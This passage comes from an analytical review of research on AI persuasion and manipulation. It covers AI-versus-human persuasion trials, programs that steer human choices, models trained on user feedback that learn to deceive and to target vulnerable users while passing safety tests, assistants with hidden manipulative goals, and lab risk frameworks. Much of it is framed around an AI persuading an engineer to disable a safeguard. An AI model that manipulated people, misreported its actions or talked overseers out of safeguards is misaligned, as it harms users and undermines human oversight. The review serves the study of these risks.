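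An AI would find it hardest to match the control some human persuaders have had over people's surroundings. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words, and Jones could isolate his followers from anyone who disagreed with him. An AI that runs an engineer's software could choose which reports he sees first and which option is already selected, much as the cafeteria set portion sizes. But it could not easily stop him from having lunch with a colleague who thinks the request is odd. In Milgram's laboratory, seeing the two actors refuse to go on led most of the volunteers to stop.

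## Controlled experiments that compare AI with human persuaders

Human persuaders in history succeeded through luck, timing and their choice of target as well as skill. Experiments can separate skill from these other factors by giving people and AI systems the same task and assigning listeners to them at random.

An early AI debating system could not match professional debaters, but within a few years language models did better. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans short political messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4 or by political consultants. GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further on a 100-point scale. Telling GPT-4 to write like a Democrat or a Republican made no significant difference overall.

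Other researchers tested persuasion in conversation. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Salvi and colleagues found that a language model was more likely than a human opponent to increase people's agreement with its position. But Liu, Salvi and colleagues point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that the human persuaders in early comparisons often had little reason to try hard.

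### What a few points mean

Most of these experiments ask people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Suppose, as an illustration, that attitudes to a policy follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and that a conversation moves everyone by s points. The share of people above the midpoint is then

Φ(s/25),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. A shift of 5 points gives Φ(0.2), or about 0.58, so about 8 per cent of people cross from opposing the policy to supporting it.

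A five-point shift would be enough to decide many referendums, but everyone it moves past 50 started between 45 and 50, so they were nearly undecided. An engineer who rated his willingness to disable a safeguard at 10 would move to 15 and still refuse.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. They ran four experiments and registered their plans before collecting the data. In 18,978 typed conversations, a human or an AI tried to persuade 6,923 people in the UK, who were not told which they were talking to.

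In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers used several leading models as AI persuaders, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instructed them to argue from facts and evidence. They measured each persuader's effect against that of a non-political conversation with an AI.

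The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved attitudes, and how much further the AI moved them. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of an online panel | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 panel members | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
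| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 extra per conversation; choice of issues; 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, but about £10 extra per conversation; 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

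The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. For the second experiment, the researchers gave them a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much they had changed each listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (-0.5 to 2.5).

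Skill made little difference among the humans. The elite debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random panel members did, a smaller gap than the one between the AI and the debaters. The most persuasive individual moved people an estimated 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI. In the bell-curve illustration, 9.9 points would move about 15 per cent of people across the midpoint, and 13.9 points about 21 per cent.

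Someone as persuasive as the founder of a successful cult might still have beaten the AI, but nobody in this sample stood out that way. Such a person may have little chance to stand out in fourteen minutes of typing.

The AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial attitudes and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up. Part of this difference may be because people who already agree have less room to move. It is still some evidence that AI is good at more than reinforcing people's existing views.

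The ranking of the persuaders is more trustworthy than the size of any one effect. Professional canvassers moved these volunteers by 6.9 points, while campaign contact close to a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The volunteers, however, were discussing policies rather than candidates, and they answered right after the conversation.

### Donations

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more than that group.

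The AI outperformed the canvassers by 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). This difference is a better guide than Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate that the AI was nearly three times as effective, because the canvassers' own effect is so uncertain (0.0 to 12.8 pence). The canvassers had to type, though they normally meet people in person, and the main conclusion in the revised version of the paper covers only text-based conversation.

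This result shows that persuasion can change what people do, not only what they tell researchers. But the donations were fractions of a pound, and many donors were presumably glad to give. Giving 17 pence to a children's charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically 4 to 10 months after the conversation, attitudes had moved much of the way back to where they started, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers also offered people in the donation experiment another £1, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on how much they gave. An AI that needed loyal supporters would probably have to keep talking to them.

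### Speed, length and facts

The second experiment gives the best evidence of why the AI won. In the first experiment, debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. So the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 51 words. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, -1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the AI without them.

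The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Once the researchers controlled for that number, AI and human persuaders showed no clear difference in persuasiveness.

This strongly suggests that the AI's lead came from supplying more information faster. It is less clear that facts alone explain the lead, because the restriction changed several things at once. People who talked to the slowed AI thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, but they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about 5 claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so something besides the number of facts must have helped persuade their listeners.

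The researchers had also told the AI to argue with facts, so its reliance on them doesn't show what method it would have chosen on its own.

The experiment also does not explain the AI's success with donations, because the researchers did not test a slowed AI in that contest. Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods of encouraging donations they were asked about, including helping people plan what to do and building their commitment. The AI's instructions covered only one of the seven. This may mean that the AI used more methods than its instructions required, or that people who liked the conversation rated everything about it highly.

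### Testing other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study published in *Science*, did compare different methods. In its three experiments, UK adults had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000, but that count has since needed correction.

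Before each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. Some came from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out and shares personal experiences. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than this basic instruction.

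Hackenburg and colleagues also tested personalisation, which many people fear most. They gave models a listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions trained them with details such as age, gender and political party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and never more than 1 point. This is good evidence that a short profile doesn't reveal a major vulnerability, but much weaker evidence about what an AI could find by reading years of someone's private messages.

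Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of about 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. This result is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which implies that more capable models should influence people more. The gains are also gradual, as sceptics of a hard takeoff would expect. However, computing power is only a rough guide to capability, and models with different later training did not follow the trend reliably.

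Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. OpenAI does not disclose exactly how it trained them, but an update apparently made a product that people already used much more persuasive.

The researchers then trained a system specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The effect of one small model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Someone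 with modest resources could therefore build a system about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

Of all the tests in these studies, this comes closest to a search for unknown weak points. The program chose whatever it expected to change minds, whether or not it was a good argument. In the open-source models, it increased the number of factual claims by about 1.15 per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each extra claim went with an increase of 0.30 points, so the extra claims might account for

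1.15 × 0.30 = about 0.35 points

out of the gain of 2.3. The rest could have come from better facts, clearer wording or a more confident tone. In the whole study, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and 75 per cent among models whose developers had trained them extensively. An unknown weak point could be hiding in the remainder, but nothing in the results suggests one. Choosing among a dozen ordinary replies is also an unlikely way to find a message that nobody could have imagined.

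### The cost in accuracy

Human and AI fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims in the *Science* study as accurate. The more persuasive systems were often less accurate. For example, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims may appear because a model that tries to produce many facts quickly runs out of accurate ones.

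These results blur the line between honest persuasion and manipulation. A listener can inspect factual claims in principle, but few people will check dozens of them during a conversation. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which some 30 per cent were inaccurate. If 7 of the 22 are false and someone checks 3 at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

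1 - (15/22 × 14/21 × 13/20) = about 70 per cent.

Even a brief check would therefore often show an engineer that the AI's case was unreliable. Checking would help less against an AI that stated only true facts but left out the important ones.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's preferences between candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations moved preferences more than traditional political advertisements do. Models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

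A conversation with AI can therefore sway even people who are loyal to a party. But the volunteers had agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign must first get a voter's attention.

### Misleading people who want the right answer

Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers while a persuader tried to mislead them. This came closer to testing whether an AI can get people to act against their own interests than experiments on policy opinions, which show only that an AI can change what people think of a policy.

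Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. In a live chat, a persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding. Participants knew that the persuader might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. This fell to 62.4 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answers, and to 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy almost twice as much as the human persuaders did, turning about one in five of the answers people would otherwise have got right into wrong ones. The mistakes reduced people's earnings.

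A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans, though it was better at getting people to choose wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment. Still, it suggests that whether an AI persuades better than humans do depends on the model as well as the task.

People also began to resist Claude's advice. On the first question, they followed it about 13 percentage points more often than people followed a human's. The lead shrank by about 1 point with each question after that, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. Liu and colleagues found no such change among people dealing with a human persuader.

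Sceptics can reasonably see this as people developing a defence within a single quiz. But Claude had instructions to mislead them on about half the questions, so they had many chances to notice. An engineer would have far fewer chances to notice an AI that gave him good advice for a year and deceived him once.

Liu and colleagues also found a possible alternative to the explanation based on facts. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically explained part of its success even after they controlled for message length. People may have taken its confidence as a sign that it knew the answer. The evidence is limited, because DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive. If confidence was the cause, Claude was exploiting a weakness that swindlers already use.

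None of these experiments settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People in the quiz lost money by following bad advice, but the humans persuading them had no special training. The debaters and canvassers were experts, but they were trying to change opinions or raise money for charity.

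### Mechanisms and ceilings

These experiments support the sceptics' view of how AI persuades. The AI's measured advantage comes mostly from supplying more information faster, so we don't need a hidden weak point to explain it. People could have predicted that a knowledgeable persuader who replied almost instantly would win many arguments.

An organisation could also defend itself against this advantage by requiring any AI that advises on safeguards to keep its messages short, and by giving its engineers time to check them. Such a rule might help, because the slowed AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. But it would not be enough, because that AI still changed attitudes about as much as the debaters did.

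The results count more strongly against sceptics who think human persuaders are already close to the limit of persuasion. In typed arguments about policy, champion debaters were not close to it, even with money at stake and hours of preparation. Their own speed partly limited them, and their listeners could have been persuaded further.

There may be another ceiling not far above the AI's performance, because the listener has to read what it writes. Raising the number of claims from 12 to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, which is

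4.2 / log₂(37/12) = about 2.6 points

for each doubling. If this pattern continued and facts were the whole cause, gaining another 10 points would take more than 500 claims in one conversation. The AI's replies already came to roughly 1,800 words, which would take the average adult at least seven minutes to read. An AI that relied on quantity would soon need more of the listener's time. A more intelligent one might instead choose better facts, and these experiments put no limit on what that could achieve.

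The AI's lead over humans may also be smaller in speech. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people usually talk at around 150. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented everyone from pasting text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them further. A canvasser faces neither restriction and can see the listener's face. But a human speaker would still lack the AI's store of facts, and AI systems can talk too.

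### Ethics rules and paid volunteers

An AI trying to get a safeguard disabled might threaten an engineer, pose as his manager, cut him off from his friends or encourage a secret relationship over many months. Ethics committees would not let researchers do these things to volunteers. The experiments therefore leave out many of the methods that the worst human manipulators use, and do not test whether AI would be better than humans at using them.

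The volunteers were in some ways easier to persuade than the engineer would be. The researchers paid them to take part, and many people outside an experiment would not spend 14 minutes reading an AI's arguments about pensions. The volunteers could also change their minds about the monarchy without losing their jobs or having to explain themselves to colleagues.

In other ways, the experiments made persuasion harder. The persuaders were strangers to their listeners and had only one short conversation on any given issue. An AI that someone consulted every day would not have these disadvantages. But it might be competing with a friend or colleague whom the listener had trusted for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to such people.

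The AI in these studies also had little reason or opportunity to invent a new kind of manipulation. Researchers usually told it which method to use, and it could only send text. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had invented one anyway. For the 2026 experiments, the UK AI Security Institute allowed the researchers to publish only 24 example conversations, partly because someone could use the full set to train more persuasive models. Other researchers can check the published counts of facts and the listeners' ratings, but an unfamiliar technique might not show up in either.

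## Experiments that search for weak points in human judgement

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell an AI to argue for a position and measure how far people change their minds. This does not show whether an AI could find a weak point in human judgement without a psychologist's help. A few experiments come closer. In some, a program searches for whatever influences its targets most. In others, researchers give an assistant a hidden goal and study the effect on people who rely on its advice.

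### Steering simple choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people in three simple tasks. They used the same method each time:

1. They fitted a neural network to records of people doing the task, so that it could predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against this network. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or won, and scored points when that person behaved as the researchers wanted.
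3. They tried the trained adversary on human volunteers.

Nobody gave the adversary any psychological theory. It had only the simulated person to practise on.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a happy or sad face told them whether they had won. The adversary set in advance which squares would win on each turn, but it had to give each square exactly 25 wins, so neither was better than the other. The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157. These volunteers chose the square the adversary was promoting 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards.

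The adversary managed this by controlling which wins people saw. It tended to place the promoted square's wins on turns when the person was likely to choose that square, and to use up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to choose it. Suppose someone chose the promoted square on 70 turns out of 100 and the adversary timed every win perfectly. That person would win on

25/70 = about 36 per cent

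of those turns, and never with the other square. Preferring the promoted square would then be quite reasonable. The adversary was mostly exploiting the fact that people learn only about the option they choose, which is a limit on their information more than a flaw in their reasoning.

The second task tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols, and it received no information about how each person was responding. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 mistakes on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

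The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round a volunteer received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also successfully trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings more equal, so the same method can steer people towards fairness.

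These results partly answer the sceptics' objection that an AI could not get enough practice on people. The adversary made its early mistakes in simulation, where nobody could notice them. In the first task it steered the simulated person to the promoted square 76 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than it later steered real people.

However, the method needed a good simulation of human choices. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of the network fitted to human choices. Against that network, this adversary reached only 58 per cent. Its advantage over an even split was less than a third of that achieved by the adversary trained on the network itself.

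An engineer deciding whether to disable a safeguard would be much harder to simulate. Nobody has records of hundreds of engineers making that decision repeatedly, and the engineer has far more than two possible responses. The volunteers also had little to lose and no colleague to consult, and the adversary controlled every reward or symbol they saw. The experiment shows that a machine can learn how to steer people when it has a good model of them and controls their feedback. It is weak evidence about what an AI could do through conversation with someone who has good reason to refuse.

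The adversary's methods were not very strange either. Swindlers have long won people's trust before betraying it, and everyone knows that attention fades. But the researchers had to study simulated games to work out what their program was doing, and they knew that it worked before they fully knew why. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

*Attractor Inversion* (2026), a later paper, tries to explain these strategies by fitting very small, interpretable networks to people's choices. It finds that, in the task with two squares, the adversary mainly changes how people respond when they do not win. Two published summaries of the paper differ on whether this alters one part of people's decision-making or reshapes the whole process. The one making the broader claim also proposes a way to audit a system's rewards for signs of covert steering. If the method works, defenders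 could look for the effect of a manipulation without already knowing how the manipulation is done.

### Images altered to mislead machines

The best evidence that people have weak points they do not know about comes from research on computer vision. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a program misidentifies it, such as by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. The changes often look like meaningless noise to people, so one might expect them not to affect human vision.

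Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image alterations that fool computer vision programs also affect people. They adjusted many different vision programs to resemble the first stages of human vision, made alterations that fooled them, and briefly showed the altered images to people. The alterations influenced what people thought they saw. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that such changes can shift human judgements, though they affected machines far more than people.

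Other research suggests caution about how much people and machines have in common here. An earlier experiment suggested that people could often tell which label a program would give to a strange adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) repeated the test with harder alternatives. A program had labelled one image, containing a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano, and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which all share that feature. With controls of this kind, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance. Elsayed and colleagues asked a different question, so this does not contradict their work, but it shows how easily the choice of alternatives can exaggerate the similarity.

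These image experiments give some support to the first step in the argument, that people have weak points beyond those already known. Researchers discovered this sensitivity while studying machines, and could search for it without experimenting on people because alterations designed for a program also affected human vision, though only weakly. An AI might likewise find weaknesses in human judgement by studying systems that resemble people in some respects.

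But slightly changing what someone thinks an image shows is far from controlling what they do. Nothing in these studies suggests an effect on behaviour as large as that of Alexander's imagined sound, which makes every listener obedient. A small bias could matter for someone who makes thousands of quick visual judgements, such as a luggage screener, but it would matter much less for an engineer who has an afternoon to read a request.

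### Finding the people who are easiest to manipulate

An AI could exploit a weakness that only some people have if it can recognise who has it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model would learn to do this when its developers rewarded it only for pleasing users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by language models, who rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on those ratings, then repeated the process with more simulated users. The settings included therapy-like conversations, advice on whether to do something harmful, political questions and help with bookings.

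Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Nobody had told the model to use the second tactic, which is a fairly subtle manipulation.

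Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful answers. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and some scored better.

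It is easy to see how an average could hide this. If a model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful answers would be only 2 per cent. A reviewer who read n randomly chosen conversations would come across at least one vulnerable user with probability

1 - 0.98^n,

which reaches 95 per cent at 149 conversations. That is not many, but the conversations must come from real use. A standard set of test questions might include no vulnerable users at all, however long it was.

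Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. This supports the worry that penalising manipulation can teach a system to hide it.

The users, however, were programs. The researchers had asked another model to write background details implying that some of them were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real people seldom reveal such traits so clearly. The experiment shows that training can produce unintended selective manipulation, provided that some users reward it and leave recognisable clues. It doesn't show that the model could find an unknown weakness in a human being. Williams and colleagues think that at least a small minority of real users would reward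 manipulation, which seems likely because people often enjoy agreement and can't penalise a lie they haven't noticed.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

Two trials have tested deliberately manipulative assistants on people. The smaller one, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was meant to help them. The second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychological research.

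Each participant considered three imaginary problems, about either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with hidden long-term costs. Participants rated all four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

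In the purchasing problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of cases with the second assistant and 60 per cent with the third. The rate with the helpful assistant was 28 per cent in the detailed results and 36 per cent in the paper's summary, so the hidden goal roughly doubled it. In the emotional problems, the rate was 42 per cent with both manipulative assistants and 13 per cent with the helpful one.

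The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, but it may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchasing problems, 29 per cent of people whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 per cent of those whose assistant did not. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful. These figures are rough because the groups were small and nobody asked participants directly about hidden motives.

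This trial had a good control, because everyone talked to an AI and only its goal and instructions differed. But participants were choosing between unbranded products for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose, so it made sense to defer to an adviser that seemed well informed. The result is mainly evidence that people trust an assistant whose interests they have no reason to doubt, which is a familiar and serious weakness.

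Google DeepMind ran a much larger trial, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine experiments about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. In some conversations, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the rest, they did not mention those tactics and instructed it not to deceive people or invent information.

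The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched to the one being promoted, calculated from the published results.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI did best with investments and worst with health, where the cards were unusually persuasive and people found the AI repetitive. Success in one field therefore did not reliably predict success in another. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A weak point that an AI found in one population might not exist in another, which would make a single trick that works on everyone less likely.

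Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act. Participants in the investment experiment received a small bonus, which they could keep or stake on the strategy they had chosen. In the group that read cards, 52 per cent staked some of it, compared with 60 and 62 per cent in the two groups that talked to the AI. The stake could double or halve, so staking it was not clearly a mistake. In the policy experiment, talking to the AI made people more willing to sign a petition, but the increase in donations could have been due to chance.

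No group in this design talked to an AI without a covert goal, so some of the difference may come from being able to ask questions and understand the subject better, as the researchers suggest for investments. Sabour and colleagues avoided that problem, but their trial was much smaller and its choices were hypothetical. Neither trial included human manipulators, so neither can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trained people.

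Both trials suggest that crude manipulation adds little to the effect of a hidden goal. In the policy experiment, 30 per cent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 9 per cent when they did not, but Gemini was about equally successful either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

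To count manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight that experts had helped to select. The model was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set made up largely of difficult cases. A more basic problem is that the list cannot include a tactic nobody has imagined. The experiment could still detect such a tactic through its results, if people changed their minds unusually often in conversations where the model found none of the eight.

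### Why persuading a model is not the same as persuading a person

Researchers can run far more tests, and harsher ones, if language models take the place of human targets. The Frontier AI Risk Management report of February 2026 used tests in which models try to persuade other models. The results give some evidence of whether a model will attempt manipulation and what methods it tries, but little evidence of whether those methods would work on people.

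When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of the AI's replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30 to 65 per cent when it was instructed to manipulate, and from 9 to 22 per cent when it was not. The researchers think this was probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They also told some simulated participants to accept the AI's advice and others to resist it, so any measure of how easily these participants gave in would partly reflect those instructions.

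A language model playing an engineer can describe a fear of losing his job, but it has no job to lose. It also doesn't take a night to reconsider a decision or discuss it with a friend unless the test includes those steps. The model might also be swayed by a strange string of text that would only puzzle a human reader, or share a weakness with the persuading model because both were trained on similar data.

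Simulated targets are still useful if researchers check the results on people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Without that check, a high success rate against a simulated engineer could mean that real engineers are vulnerable or that the simulation is poor.

### How laboratories have judged the risk

AI companies have reached different conclusions about how to manage the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous abilities, originally included persuasion among its tracked categories. The first version, from 2023, reserved the highest level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which is close to the strong claim about manipulation.

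OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that meet a set of criteria, including that the company can measure the risk and that the harm would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion instead through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The removal changed which risks the framework covered and was not a finding that AI could not manipulate people.

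By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues developed their trial from the tests Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro, which the company judged to be below the threshold.

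OpenAI relies heavily on noticing misuse after a model is in use. This works much better for manipulation that spreads slowly and leaves records, such as a political campaign run through fake accounts, than for an AI that needs to deceive one engineer once. Testing before release could give an earlier warning, but the experiments involve made-up supplements and bonuses of a pound or two, and researchers have to infer from them whether a model could cause the severe harm that Google DeepMind's threshold describes. No one has shown how well success in these experiments predicts success when a person has something serious to lose.

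## What deployed systems have done to people's beliefs and behaviour

Campaigns and propagandists have tried for several years to influence the public with language models, mostly with little success. Some of the most serious recorded effects came from chatbots that nobody had instructed to influence people.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is now more persuasive than experts in experiments, and asks why the effect is so hard to find elsewhere. He mainly examines the US midterm elections of November 2026, looking at AI-generated advertisements, AI text messages and the results.

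The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 AI-generated political advertisements by early September, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The group's estimate later rose to at least $187 million, more than 90 per cent of it in support of Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Both totals are minimums, because many advertisements carry no label and the researchers had to spot them. Even so, $187 million would be only about 2 per cent of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political spending, had forecast for the whole two-year election cycle.

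In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026), "AI-generated" refers to the pictures. The Wesleyan researchers explain that the category ranges from deepfakes, which show people doing things they never did, to ordinary footage touched up with AI. One advertisement put a Michigan Senate candidate and three prominent left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse. Even an exact measurement of the effects of such advertisements would reveal little about how an AI could influence voters by talking to them.

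Nobody seems to have measured this. The judgement that the advertisements failed comes from strategists. NHPR quotes one who thought they were not pivotal and another who could not remember any of them but still thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's message. Most political advertising has very small effects, so a forgettable advertisement could still work about as well as most.

Text messages are a better test, because here the AI holds a conversation. Tadepalli reports that 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed for an hour or more. On these figures, 100,000 texts would produce

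100,000 × 0.017 × (0.10 to 0.20) = 170 to 340

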